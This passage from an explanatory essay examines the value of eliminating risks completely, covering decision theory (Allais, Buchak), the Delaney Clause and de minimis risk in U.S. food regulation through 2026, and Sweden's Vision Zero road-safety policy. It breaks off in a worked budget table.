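### Costs that end when the hazard is gone

A capped landfill needs inspection for as long as the waste stays there. If inspections cost $200,000 a year and the owner discounts future costs at 4 per cent a year, all future inspections together cost about $5 million in today's money. The owner could sensibly pay up to $5 million more to remove the waste than to cap it, even if both left the same risk. Eradicating smallpox brought a similar saving, because countries could stop routine vaccination, which they would have had to continue indefinitely if the disease had only become rare.

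The saving depends on the precautions stopping. A parent who buys a harmless insecticide no longer needs to lock it away, but still needs the lock if there is bleach in the same cupboard. The argument therefore supports paying a premium to remove the last hazard that requires a precaution, not to remove any one hazard completely.

Liability works similarly. A firm whose product injures a few people a year needs lawyers, insurance and records, and some of these cost nearly as much for two injuries as for ten. Making the product harmless saves the firm these costs and the compensation it pays. The public saves less, because compensation only transfers money from the firm to the injured.

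The attention people save when a risk is eliminated is harder to count. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people often fail to insure against rare disasters, even at good prices, because finding out the true probability takes effort. Eliminating the risk spares them that effort, but so does ignoring it. Eliminating a risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore saves attention only for people who would otherwise keep thinking about it. Those who had already dismissed it save none, and they may be among the many who offered nothing for insurance in the experiments on worry.

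### Certainty for its own sake

Allais thought that a rational person could value security without any of these reasons. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, writes that Allais used his questions to argue about how "the rational man" chooses, not to describe real people, and cared more about whether the person was rational than about whether each choice was. Clark, in *Allais Paradox*, gives one of Allais's arguments in modern money. A man prefers a virtually certain £2 million to a one-in-a-billion chance of a quintillion pounds, although the gamble is worth a billion pounds on average. Allais asked who could call this man irrational. He thought prudent people begin by fixing the largest loss they are willing to risk.

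This justifies paying for safety, but not paying extra to reduce a risk to exactly zero. The man in the example accepts a "practical certainty", and *A Million for Sure* describes Allais's explanation as a preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty. A risk of 1 in a million surely falls within that neighbourhood, so Allais's argument gives little reason to spend much on removing it.

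Allais also accused American theorists of neglecting dispersion, the spread of possible results. Whether the last step, from 1 in 1,000 to zero, reduces dispersion more than the step from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 depends on the measure. The variance of a risk p is p × (1 − p), and it falls by almost exactly the same amount in both steps. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, falls 2.4 times as much in the last step.

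The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, has worked out a theory of this kind in detail. For a gamble with two outcomes, she proposes

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that each person chooses. When r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. When r(p) = p², someone who values money in proportion to its amount would value an even chance of $100 at $25. People with functions of this shape give an increase in probability more weight when the outcome is already likely. Buchak argues that r represents neither a belief nor a desire but how a person chooses to pursue their aims, and that rationality does not dictate one answer. With r(p) = p², people can make both of Allais's choices without inconsistency.

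However, the function adds only a very small premium for eliminating small risks. With r(p) = p², cutting a risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 is worth 0.001997 of the difference between illness and health, and eliminating the remaining risk is worth 0.001999, which is 0.1 per cent more. The health officer's programme A is still worth about one and a half times as much as programme B, and the roulette victim would still pay the same to remove both of two bullets as to remove one of four. A large premium requires a function that rises very steeply, or jumps, just before certainty. Buchak's theory permits such functions, but the most extreme of them describes a person who cares only about the worst possible outcome and would pay nothing for a reduction that left any risk.

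In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) raise a deeper problem. Buchak's theory is meant to apply to a person's whole situation, and someone who is sure of winning a million still doesn't know how the rest of life will go. They find that when Allais's gambles are described in one natural way that allows for this uncertainty, her model favours taking risks instead of avoiding them. Similarly, removing one illness leaves all the others, so nobody's chance of staying healthy reaches 100 per cent, and even a risk function that jumped at certainty would add nothing to the value of programme B.

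In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) defend Allais's choices by arguing that winning nothing is worse for someone who could have taken a sure prize. Suppose £2,400 is worth 1, £2,500 is worth 1.04 and ordinarily winning nothing is worth 0. A 33 per cent chance of £2,500 is then worth 0.3432, and a person should prefer it to a 34 per cent chance of £2,400, worth 0.34. The same person should still take a certain £2,400 over a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of £2,500, a 66 per cent chance of £2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, provided that winning nothing after refusing the sure sum is worth less than −0.32.

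The equivalent for a risk is to treat harm as worse when the victim could have eliminated the risk and chose not to. If the harm is a third worse, the last step, which eliminates the risk, is worth a third more than its ordinary value. Unlike the premium for worry, this one grows with the size of the step. Bradley and Stefánsson don't require the person to feel regret, which matters for risks of death because someone who has died can't feel it.

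Defenders of independence consider such comparisons irrelevant. The economist Paul Samuelson argued that a coin can't land both heads and tails, so the prize for one result should not affect how anyone judges the prize for the other. A reader commenting on *The Noble Savage* (2010), another post on Landsburg's blog, objected that wanting a dog depends on whether one already has a dog. Samuelson's argument doesn't apply to that case, because a person can own two dogs at once. Bradley and Stefánsson reply to Samuelson that independence does not follow even if only actual events matter. They also prove that, in their framework, independence would stop people from learning about one option from another. For example, someone who has one of two boxes, and knows that one of them contains a prize, learns that their own would lose when they hear that the other would win.

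The sure-loss argument against a taste for certainty, which the roulette problem illustrated, works only when a person decides in stages and someone charges them for each change of mind. It has little force against a person buying one bottle of insecticide. It is a stronger objection to preferences based on regret, because a person whose regret depends on which options are available may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage could be about whether such cycles are acceptable, rather than about independence.

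### Spending one's own money and other people's

People don't need anyone's approval to spend their own money on certainty, but they may still want to know whether they would pay as much after seeing the true risk figures.

An official choosing for many people has fewer of these reasons to pay for certainty. In the health officer's district of 10,000 people, neither programme makes any resident certain of staying well, and B allows 10 more cases a year. If residents worry as long as any serious illness threatens them, B doesn't relieve their worry either. It could be the better choice only if they worry about each illness separately. Even then, with a case valued at $10,000, as in the earlier example, each resident would have to value relief from worrying about the smaller illness at more than $10 a year.

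The same arithmetic gives the best case for the landfill respondents who favored complete cleanup even when it allowed one more cancer a year. Complete cleanup would have freed 1 million people from the risk. At $14.2 million per cancer prevented, the value the U.S. Department of Transportation uses for a death, the choice would be justified if relief were worth more than $14.20 a year to each resident. But residents would feel that relief only if they knew about a risk of 4 in a million, worried about it and believed the announcement that it was gone.

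Fairness may count against eliminating a risk. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a case in which two patients have equal claims to one kidney, and many people would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them. Similarly, an official who cares about giving everyone a chance has a reason not to clean up one city's landfill completely and leave the other city's as it was.

People have long disagreed about whether governments should count worry at all. In 1992 the economist Paul Portney published a thought experiment about a town called Happyville, where each of the 1,000 adults would pay $1,000 a year to remove a substance from the drinking water. Leading experts have found the substance harmless, but the residents distrust all government officials, don't believe the finding and are still frightened.

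Those who would remove a risk that residents fear say that fear is a real harm, whatever its cause, and that removal would make the residents better off by their own standards. Their opponents say that the spending does not improve health, that paying to relieve fear encourages people to spread it, and that frightened people favour precautions that no plausible analysis supports. Some precautions also create danger, as when extra airport security leads people to drive instead of fly. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, warned that policies driven by households' reactions to uncertain risks in drinking water may misallocate money.

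Whether worry justifies paying for certainty depends largely on whether information would calm people, and the evidence is divided. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther found that worry follows beliefs about probability, in which case explaining the facts should relieve it more cheaply than removing a harmless substance. But the shock experiment suggests that worry hardly responds to probability. If so, the facts may not help, and removing the substance could be the only way to relieve the worry.

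It also matters who pays. The residents of Happyville would spend their own money, so their decision is close to a joint private purchase. A national agency that paid for the same treatment would be using money that could protect other people. If the agency wants to count relief from worry, it should count it as a separate benefit, with evidence that the measure would end the worry. If it instead raised the value of each life saved to account for worry, it would also credit that relief to rules that leave some risk and don't end the worry.

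## The Delaney Clause and the idea of a negligible risk

An agency that spends public money can usually weigh the benefit of eliminating the last of a risk against the cost. The U.S. Congress removed that choice for one kind of risk in 1958, when it passed the Delaney Clause, named after its sponsor, Representative James Delaney. The clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. It is a zero-tolerance rule, which forbids any amount of a hazard, however small the risk.

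Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, describes the ban's origins. The original bill required only that an additive be safe. The FDA's parent department opposed a specific ban on carcinogens, but withdrew its objection once the wording left the agency's scientists free to judge what animal tests showed. The department's spokesmen then claimed that the law would mean the same without the clause. Congress adopted an almost identical rule for colour additives in 1960 and a similar one for residues of animal drugs in 1968.

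For other hazards, the FDA considers how much of an additive people are likely to consume, and it can approve small amounts of a substance that would be poisonous in large ones. For cancer, its scientists decide only whether the substance causes it, and if they find that it does, the law requires a ban.

### Why zero seemed workable

In 1960, Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, gave Congress the scientific argument for the clause. He testified that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, so the agency had no basis for choosing one. People were already exposed to carcinogens they could not avoid, he argued, which made it more important not to add others on purpose. He said that if scientists ever found a sound way to set a safe dose, the department would ask Congress for the power to use it.

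The ban also seemed to require little sacrifice. In 1958 scientists knew of only four substances that caused cancer in humans, and Delaney told the 1960 hearings that colour additives had no value except "eye appeal". A ban that requires almost no sacrifice can be worthwhile even if the risk is tiny. Uncertainty about the size of the risk strengthened the case, because removing a carcinogen was the only measure whose effect nobody had to estimate.

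### How better science widened the ban

By 1978 researchers had identified 37 substances that caused cancer in humans and more than 500 that caused it in animals. Some had been in food for decades. Manufacturers had sold saccharin since the early 1900s, but tests did not link it to cancer in animals until the early 1970s. When the FDA moved to ban it in 1977, the public reacted with what Merrill (1979) called incredulity. Congress stopped the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that saccharin caused the tumours through a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

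More sensitive instruments also widened the ban, because the law counts a substance that seeps into food from its packaging as an additive, and the instruments kept finding such traces. In *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered plastic drinks bottles made with acrylonitrile. The court accepted that some molecules of any container will pass into the drink, so on a literal reading of the law every container adds something to its contents. It told the FDA to reconsider its ban on the bottles and said that the agency could disregard seepage "so negligible as to present no public health or safety concerns".

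That ruling was about what counts as an additive, and the Delaney Clause was not at issue. It let the FDA decide that a trace of a substance was not an additive, but it did not let the agency approve an additive that caused cancer. In *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), the Sixth Circuit upheld the FDA's approval of a green dye that contained traces of a carcinogen, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in test animals.

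### From "no residue" to one in a million

In 1962 Congress allowed farmers to give animals cancer-causing drugs, such as the growth hormone DES, if inspectors using an approved method found no residue in the meat. Whether they found any depended on their instruments, so the rule would have become stricter each time chemists improved them. The FDA therefore had to set a number for how sensitive a method needed to be.

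In 1961, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute suggested treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety". The FDA proposed that figure in 1973 and relaxed it to 1 in a million in 1977. Neither number came from comparing the harm prevented with the cost of preventing it. A later opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*, refers to residues at or above the "no residue" level, as if that were an ordinary quantity. In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, Cooper, a former FDA chief counsel, describes how such steps made the agency more confident about calculating risks.

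The calculation starts with animals given high doses, because no practical experiment has enough rats to reveal a risk of 1 in a million. Scientists then estimate the effect of smaller doses, often by assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose. On that assumption, if a dose gives tumours to an extra 10 per cent of rats, a dose 100,000 times smaller would cause one extra cancer per million people exposed for life. The true risk could be lower, or even zero.

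One in a million became a common threshold for negligible risk, although the EPA tolerates higher risks at Superfund sites. For pesticides, the agency generally defined a negligible risk as an added lifetime risk of 1 in a million or less, according to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress.

### Two dyes and a peanut

In 1986 the FDA tried to apply the convention to the Delaney Clause itself. Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, two dyes for lipstick, face powder and other cosmetics, caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists put the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The FDA approved both, saying it could generally make an exception for any lifetime risk below 1 in a million. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

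The FDA relied on the de minimis doctrine, named after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A de minimis risk is one judged too small for law or policy to act on. Courts generally let an agency exempt trivial cases when regulating them would achieve almost nothing, unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". An agency may not use the doctrine to defeat the purpose of a law, or to avoid a rule merely because its costs exceed its benefits.

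The judges accepted that the risks were trivial, and the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) includes some comparisons from the cosmetics industry.

| Exposure | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|
| Orange No. 17 in cosmetics | At most 1 in 19 billion |
| Red No. 19 in cosmetics | At most 1 in 9 million |
| One peanut every 250 days with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural mould poison | 1 in a million |
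| Spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger, instead of Washington | 1 in a million |
| Smoking, for the average male smoker | More than 1 in 5 |

They nevertheless ruled, "with some reluctance", that the FDA had to reject the dyes. In the neighbouring paragraph of the law, Congress had given the agency discretion over every other hazard, but it had withheld that discretion for cancer. In 1960 some scientists had asked the House committee to let the FDA permit minute amounts of a carcinogen if experts thought them probably harmless. The committee refused because it thought this would weaken the clause. The judges also rejected the FDA's fallback argument that a dye with so small a risk to people does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense.

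The court did not object to small risks in general. It had recently held that the Clean Air Act's phrase "an ample margin of safety" did not require air free of all risk. It decided the cosmetics case on the basis of what Congress had chosen, and the judges could see reasons for that choice: alarm about cancer, a belief that colours were dispensable, and the possibility of changing the law later. They suggested that Congress may also have wanted to calm public fears by showing resolve.

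### Pesticides leave the clause

The EPA could allow a cancer-causing pesticide on a raw crop if the benefits outweighed the risks, but the Delaney Clause appeared to forbid any residue of it in processed food. This inconsistency became known as the Delaney paradox. A National Research Council committee examined the problem in 1987. The National Academies' *The Current System*, a chapter of the committee's report, explains that the paradox arose from the EPA's practices, growing knowledge of pesticides' dangers, and two laws that worked differently. The committee concluded that a negligible-risk standard for all food would greatly reduce people's exposure to cancer-causing pesticides with only a modest loss of benefits.

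The EPA adopted a similar standard. In 1989, the state of California, environmental groups and others petitioned the agency to apply the clause strictly, but it refused to do so for pesticides whose risk it considered de minimis. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a federal appeals court in California later ruled that the EPA had broken the law by allowing four such pesticides in processed food.

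The ruling also threatened the use of pesticides on raw crops, because the EPA's policy was to withdraw a pesticide from a raw crop if the agency could not approve the residue in the processed food. A ban on residues in raisins, for example, could have ended a pesticide's use on grapes. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that California growers used benomyl, one of the four pesticides, on about 40 crops that were processed. A farm spokesman thought the growers could probably find other chemicals or methods.

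Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm, whether the food is raw or processed. For cancer, the House committee expected the agency to treat a lifetime risk of up to about 1 in a million as meeting that test. The clause still applies to other additives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*.

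### Red No. 3 and the actions of 2026

The most prominent recent use of the clause concerned Red No. 3, a dye that American manufacturers had used in food since 1907. In 1990 the FDA stopped its use in cosmetics and externally applied drugs because it had caused thyroid tumours in rats. The agency left a separate 1969 approval for food and swallowed drugs in force for another 35 years.

Consumer groups petitioned against the remaining uses in 2022, and the FDA granted the petition in January 2025. In its order, the agency accepted that the dye causes cancer in male rats "through a rat specific hormonal mechanism" and revoked the approval "as a matter of law" (Federal Register, 2025). It did not claim to be preventing human cancers, and had made clear that the evidence did not show a risk to people from the permitted uses (Food Safety, 2025). The order gave food manufacturers until 15 January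 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of drugs taken by mouth until 18 January 2028.

In July 2026 the FDA revoked its approval of Orange B, a dye for sausage casings, and proposed to do the same for Citrus Red No. 2, according to WFTV's *FDA revokes authorization for petroleum-based dye used in sausage casings* (2026). Beach (2026) writes in *Deadline looms for comments on regulation regarding food dye* that revoking approval of Citrus Red No. 2 would have virtually no effect because the industry stopped using it years ago.

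In November the FDA used the Delaney Clause to ban methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals, but only from the inks that mark fruit and vegetables. The ban takes effect on 11 January 2027 (FDA, 2026). The agency also withdrew permission to use the solvent in making three food colours, after the manufacturers' association showed that nobody still did. Coffee companies may still use it to remove caffeine while the FDA considers another petition (Brown, 2026). The FDA declined to ban that use in 1985, relying on essentially the same de minimis argument that the court rejected for cosmetics two years later. An early lawsuit against the FDA's decision failed because the court considered it premature.

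### Objections to ignoring small risks

The de minimis doctrine avoids the excesses of a zero-tolerance rule by treating a small risk as zero. Under expected utility, however, a small risk still has a small value, and rounding it down to zero creates three kinds of problem.

Negligible risks add up. If all 340 million Americans faced a 1-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from one chemical, it would cause about 340 cases over their lifetimes, or roughly five a year. The judges in the cosmetics case remarked that a person would need to be exposed to more than 2,000 such chemicals to reach a hundredth of a smoker's risk. But 2,000 chemicals at 1 in a million each would give a person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 500, which across the whole population would mean about 9,700 cancers a year. The real number would probably be lower, because regulators usually choose cautious assumptions.

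A regulator can also split a large risk until each part is negligible. Suppose a factory exposes its neighbours to a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the usual limit of 1 in a million. If the risk comes equally from 200 chemicals, each contributes 1 in 2 million and falls below the limit. Measuring risk per year instead of per lifetime has a similar effect. A lifetime risk of 1 in 20,000 is 50 times the limit, but the annual risk is only 1 in 1.4 million.

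The philosophers Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson argue in "Against the De Minimis Principle" (2020) that this problem creates a dilemma. If people apply the threshold to each possibility separately, they may ignore someone's certain death, because the death could happen in many ways that are each very unlikely. If they must combine the possibilities first, they need far more information than ordinary decision-makers have. The 1996 act requires the EPA to do some of this combining. The agency must add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, water and the home, and consider together pesticides that harm the body in the same way, but it does not have to add the risks from everything else.

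A threshold also ignores what it would cost to remove the risk. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million. At that value, and counting every cancer as a death, eliminating a lifetime risk of 1 in a million is worth $14.20 a person, or about 20 cents a year. If a safer ingredient costs a cent a year more, the change is worth making even though the risk is "negligible". Paying $1,000 a person to eliminate a risk of 1 in 100,000 would not be worth it, even though that risk is ten times the limit.

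Another way to set the threshold, which the philosopher Martin Peterson examined in 2002, is to ignore risks no greater than those that occur in nature. This at least ties the threshold to risks people already live with. But an extra cancer is just as bad for the person who gets it even if cosmic rays cause a hundred others. People may also accept natural risks only because they can't easily avoid them, whereas a manufacturer can change a dye.

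The practical defence of a threshold is that agencies have limited time and should ignore trivial risks. This is a sound reason to examine larger risks first, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that removing a small risk has no value. The argument is weaker once an agency has already studied the risk. The judges in the cosmetics case pointed out that the FDA had already paid for animal tests and then had to spend more on a risk assessment to show that the dyes qualified for the exception.

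### When a zero-tolerance rule earns its place

A zero-tolerance rule spares an agency that second assessment. To get methylene chloride out of fruit ink, the petitioners had to show only that it caused cancer in animals, without estimating how much ink people swallow or arguing with the industry about how to extrapolate from rats to humans. Such arguments can last for years, and manufacturers usually have more money for them than consumer groups do.

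The rule also leaves officials less room to yield to industry pressure. A cosmetics trade association sponsored the two dyes and prepared one of the risk assessments in their favour. The FDA agreed with the assessment, but the clause still kept the dyes off the market. Lobbyists can go to Congress instead, as in the saccharin case, but they must win a public vote there.

However, the FDA's record suggests that the clause is less self-enforcing than its wording implies. In 2026 the agency acted quickly to remove colours and solvents that hardly anyone used. But Red No. 3 stayed in food for 35 years after the FDA banned it from cosmetics because of tumours in rats, and methylene chloride is still legal in decaffeination more than 40 years after the agency accepted that it causes cancer in animals. Officials who think a ban without exceptions is foolish have a reason to delay the finding that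 would trigger it.

A better argument for the clause is that evidence about an additive's risks can be poor. Researchers knew that DES caused cancer in animals decades before 1971, when doctors linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy. The doses in meat were far smaller, but nobody in 1958 could have said with confidence which doses were safe. When so little is known, a rule that acts on animal tests alone guards against a mistake that might take a generation to discover. The argument weakens as the evidence improves. The FDA knew how Red No. 3 caused tumours in rats and had concluded that the mechanism was specific to rats, but the clause required it to disregard this.

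The usual complaint is that food companies must pay to reformulate their products to remove a dye that the FDA does not believe is harming anyone. The cost depends partly on how easily they can get other colours, which may become scarcer as companies give up synthetic dyes more generally. That shift could raise demand for natural colours by up to 500 per cent, according to *Big Food's colour promises are colliding with supply chain reality* (Hyslop, 2026). Even a tiny benefit can justify a ban if the substance is nearly worthless, as Delaney thought colours were. For Red No. 19, at its worst-case risk, a ban's benefit is about $1.60 per user over a lifetime, so the ban makes sense only if losing the dye costs users less than that. For Orange No. 17, the benefit is less than a tenth of a cent.

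Banning a carcinogen does not always make people safer. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of a manufacturer who must give up a dye with a cancer risk of 1 in 20 million and replaces it with one that carries a 1 in 10 million risk of some other serious harm. The law would permit the second dye, because the zero-risk rule applies only to cancer. In a similar case, the government cited the clause in 1969 when it banned the sweetener cyclamate, which had caused bladder tumours in rats. Soft drink companies switched to saccharin, which the FDA also tried to ban in 1977.

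The clause also leaves most dietary carcinogens in food, because it covers only what the law counts as an additive. In 2018 the FDA used it to withdraw approval from several synthetic flavourings that it did not consider a danger to the public, while the same compounds remained legal where they occur naturally, in foods such as basil and mint. Like the vaccine that gave complete protection against one of two strains, the clause offers zero risk only within one category, so its value depends on how much of the total risk that category contains. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days carries nine times the highest cancer risk that government scientists calculated for Red No. 19.

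## Vision Zero and zero-harm targets at work

The Delaney Clause can force a company to give up an ingredient that harms nobody. Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted unanimously in 1997, addresses a much larger risk. Its goal is that road traffic, which killed 541 people in the country that year, should eventually kill or seriously injure nobody. Parliament banned nothing, set no deadline for reaching zero and left officials to choose the measures.

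Until then, Swedish officials had relied heavily on weighing the cost of safer roads against the benefits. Supporters of Vision Zero objected to putting a price on a life, and argued that setting any target above zero means accepting that some people will die. Tingvall (2023), who led the change as the road administration's safety director, warns that his recollections of it are not an objective history. But in 1997 he had stated the principle that if a new road, car or rule could save lives, the authorities must always take the opportunity, unless a more cost-effective measure would bring the same benefit.

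### Roads that allow for mistakes

Safety experts traditionally blamed road users for about 95 per cent of crashes, so governments concentrated on training, warning and punishing them. Vision Zero assumes that people will always make mistakes, and expects road and vehicle designers to ensure that ordinary mistakes don't kill anyone. Drivers must still obey the law, but when they break it, designers must also look for a remedy. The designers' duty is moral, not legal, because the Swedish government rejected a proposal to write it into law. The European Commission and the World Health Organization have adopted the same approach under the name "Safe System". According to the European Road Safety Observatory's *Safe System Approach* (2022), good design encourages safe choices and still protects people who make errors.

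Speed matters most, because the energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed. Svensson compares two cars braking for the same obstacle, one from 50 km/h and the other from 60 km/h, in *Vision Zero*, a slide presentation for the Swedish Transport Administration. If both drivers react in one second and brake hard on dry asphalt, the slower car stops after 26 metres. At that point the faster car is still moving at about 41 km/h. For a pedestrian, being hit at that speed would be worse than running into a wall at 38 km/h, Usain Bolt's average speed in his record 100 metres.

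Planners therefore aim for speeds at which people usually survive a collision. These are no more than about 30 km/h where cars may hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where cars may hit each other from the side, and 70 km/h where they may collide head-on. A road with a higher limit needs a layout that prevents the relevant type of collision.

To prevent head-on collisions, Sweden began in 1998 to convert wide two-lane roads into three-lane roads with a cable barrier between the two directions. The extra lane switched sides every few kilometres so that everyone could overtake. The new layout usually fitted on the existing road, so it cost far less than a motorway. Researchers later estimated that it cut deaths on these roads by roughly three-quarters, although minor crashes became more common because drivers hit the cables. Roundabouts similarly tend to have more crashes than traffic lights, but far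 fewer that kill or seriously injure people.

Carmakers contributed too. In a 2006 study of 3,000 Swedish drivers, 82.3 per cent wore a seat belt in cars without a reminder and 98.9 per cent did in cars with one. By 2017, 97 per cent of Sweden's public buses had alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the engine.

### Deaths before and after 1997

| Year | Road deaths in Sweden | Interim target for that year |
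|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 541 | – |
| 2000 | 591 | – |
| 2007 | 471 | 270 |
| 2010 | 266 | – |
| 2018 | 324 | – |
| 2020 | 204 | 220 |
| 2025 | 203 | – |

Road deaths rose at first, and Sweden missed its first interim target by 201 deaths. It met the second in the first year of the pandemic, when people travelled less. According to Trafikanalys' official casualty statistics, *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the 2025 total was the lowest since the Second World War, and deaths per inhabitant had fallen by 71 per cent since 2000. The Swedish Transport Administration (2024) acknowledges that progress has levelled off since 2010. Deaths fell by 55 per cent in the ten years to 2010, and by 24 per cent in the fifteen years after. To meet its next target of no more than 133 deaths in 2030, Sweden would have to cut the total by another third in five years.

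These figures can't show how much of the fall Vision Zero caused. The steepest drop came between 2007 and 2010, during a recession, and recessions usually reduce road deaths. Since 2010 the statisticians have also systematically left out suicides. Cars became safer everywhere, and across the European Union deaths more than halved between 2001 and 2019, although most member countries adopted Vision Zero later or not at all. But Sweden already had some of the safest roads in the world in 1997, which left fewer easy gains.

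The evidence is better from Norway, which adopted the goal soon after Sweden. Elvik and Høye (2022), in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, report that deaths fell by 68.6 per cent and serious injuries by 50.5 per cent. The statistical models in Elvik and Nævestad's *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach* could not establish cause and effect. But the patterns matched what the theory predicted, and Elvik and Nævestad judged it "highly likely" that the approach had improved safety more than would have happened without it. Elvik's support carries some weight because he was one of the policy's earliest critics.

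In 2025 Sweden and Denmark had the safest roads in the EU, with 20 and 23 deaths per million people, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. The EU average was about 43. The EU aims to have no road deaths by 2050, but POLIS's *EU road deaths decline in 2025, but progress remains slow* (2026) reports about 19,400 deaths in 2025, 3 per cent fewer than the year before. If the toll kept falling at that rate, about 9,000 people would still die in 2050. In Norway, by contrast, the toll rose sharply in 2025, and 24 motorcyclists were among the dead, according to the news site MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years*.

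### Cities that borrowed the name

In 2014, New York became the first American city to adopt Vision Zero. Its road deaths fell from about 300 in 2013 to about 200 in 2018, then climbed above 270 in 2021. Los Angeles promised in 2015 to end traffic deaths by 2025, but they rose from fewer than 200 that year to more than 300 in 2023. Washington, D.C., aimed for zero by 2024, but had 52 deaths in 2023, twice as many as in 2015.

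Traffic deaths rose across the United States in 2020 and 2021, so the cities' policies may not be to blame for all of this. But several cities adopted the slogan and the deadline without rebuilding many streets or lowering speeds, and some relied on the police instead. Do Lee's 2018 study of New York's immigrant delivery riders reports that in 2017 officers confiscated more than 900 electric bikes and issued nearly 1,800 criminal summonses, although the riders caused few injuries. This was very different from Sweden's Vision Zero, because it punished minor offences that had little to do with fatal crashes.

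Some cities have reached zero traffic deaths for a time. Hoboken, a dense New Jersey city of about 60,000 people, had none between early 2017 and at least the start of 2025. Helsinki, where more than half the streets have a 30 km/h limit, had none in the year to July 2025. A single year without deaths can be luck, since a city that averages four a year would have none in about 2 per cent of years, but eight years in a row are hard to explain by luck.

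### Whether an unreachable goal is irrational

No country has come near zero, and known measures probably couldn't get one there. Elvik estimated in *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles* that perfect compliance with those principles, by drivers as well as designers, would cut Norwegian deaths by 50 to 70 per cent. He called the estimate conservative, but a cut of that size would still leave 30 to 50 per cent of the deaths. The Australian critic Robert Morgan thought 25 to 30 per cent of fatal and serious crashes would never go away, although he cited no published details.

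Critics conclude that aiming for zero is irrational, because people can't sensibly plan to do what they know to be impossible. In *How dreams can become reality*, the Swedish Transport Administration recalls that people dismissed zero as an "empty utopia" and replies, "Oh, how wrong they were." But the progress it cites is a fall in deaths, which doesn't answer the critics' doubt that Sweden would ever reach zero.

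Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, offer a better reply. Zero deaths would be false as a forecast, but it is a goal, which people use to choose and coordinate their actions and to motivate themselves. A goal can serve those purposes even if people never reach it, provided that they can get closer. Political movements have worked for freedom and justice in this way for centuries. On this view, a goal must also be precise enough to act on. Vision Zero gives officials a direction and an end point but no deadline, which is why Sweden added interim targets.

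The Vision Zero target also doesn't set out how much of the work each authority must do. Värnild, Johansson and Tillgren note in *National Road Safety Policy in Sweden as Reflected in Plans for Regional Transport Infrastructure* that nobody has specified the target for individual authorities. An official can therefore support the goal and leave the expensive work to other authorities.

An impossible goal might also discourage people. Edvardsson Björnberg's *Utopian Goals* considers this objection and three others, that such goals are too vague, too far-reaching to guide anyone, and morally objectionable, before cautiously defending the goals. Psychologists have found that harder goals usually draw more effort from people who accept them and are able to reach them, but a goal that looks hopeless can make people give up. When researchers interviewed 20 Swedish local politicians in the mid-2000s,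 most thought Vision Zero important but unrealistic. A few called it meaningless for that reason, while others thought it the only morally acceptable goal. The interviews can't show whether anyone worked less hard as a result. An interim target such as 220 deaths probably makes discouragement less likely, because officials can imagine meeting it. A promise of zero deaths within ten years, like that of Los Angeles, makes failure almost certain and highly visible.

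Beate Elvebakk, a Norwegian researcher, raised a different doubt in 2005. She saw little moral difference between wanting to reduce deaths as much as possible and wanting to end them, since "either way, the best one can do is one's best". Defenders answer that it matters whether officials compromise before or after they set the goal. Economic officials usually compromise first, then set a target such as an unemployment rate compatible with their other aims. The police set the goal first, since no government aims for an optimal number of manslaughters, and compromise afterwards because money is short. Vision Zero moved road safety from the first approach to the second. Officials still accept compromises, but they are supposed to treat each one as temporary and keep looking for a way to end it.

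Elvebakk also compared driving with skiing and swimming, where society accepts some deaths because people choose the risk. It is plausible that some of the 28 motorcyclists who died in Sweden in 2025 chose the risk. This is much less plausible for the 27 pedestrians, or for the nine children who died, none of whom was travelling in a car, lorry or bus. Most people also cannot practically avoid the roads.

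### Where ranking by cost would stop

Elvik criticized Vision Zero in 1999, arguing that ending road deaths could cost so much that governments and households would have less to spend on preventing other deaths, and more people would die overall. In 2003 he calculated that Swedish and Norwegian road safety policies were inefficient, and that choosing measures by cost-benefit analysis would improve safety more.

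A made-up budget shows where the two approaches part. A road authority has $100 million and can put barriers on three groups of roads.

| Roads | Cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | $40 million | 20 | $2 million |
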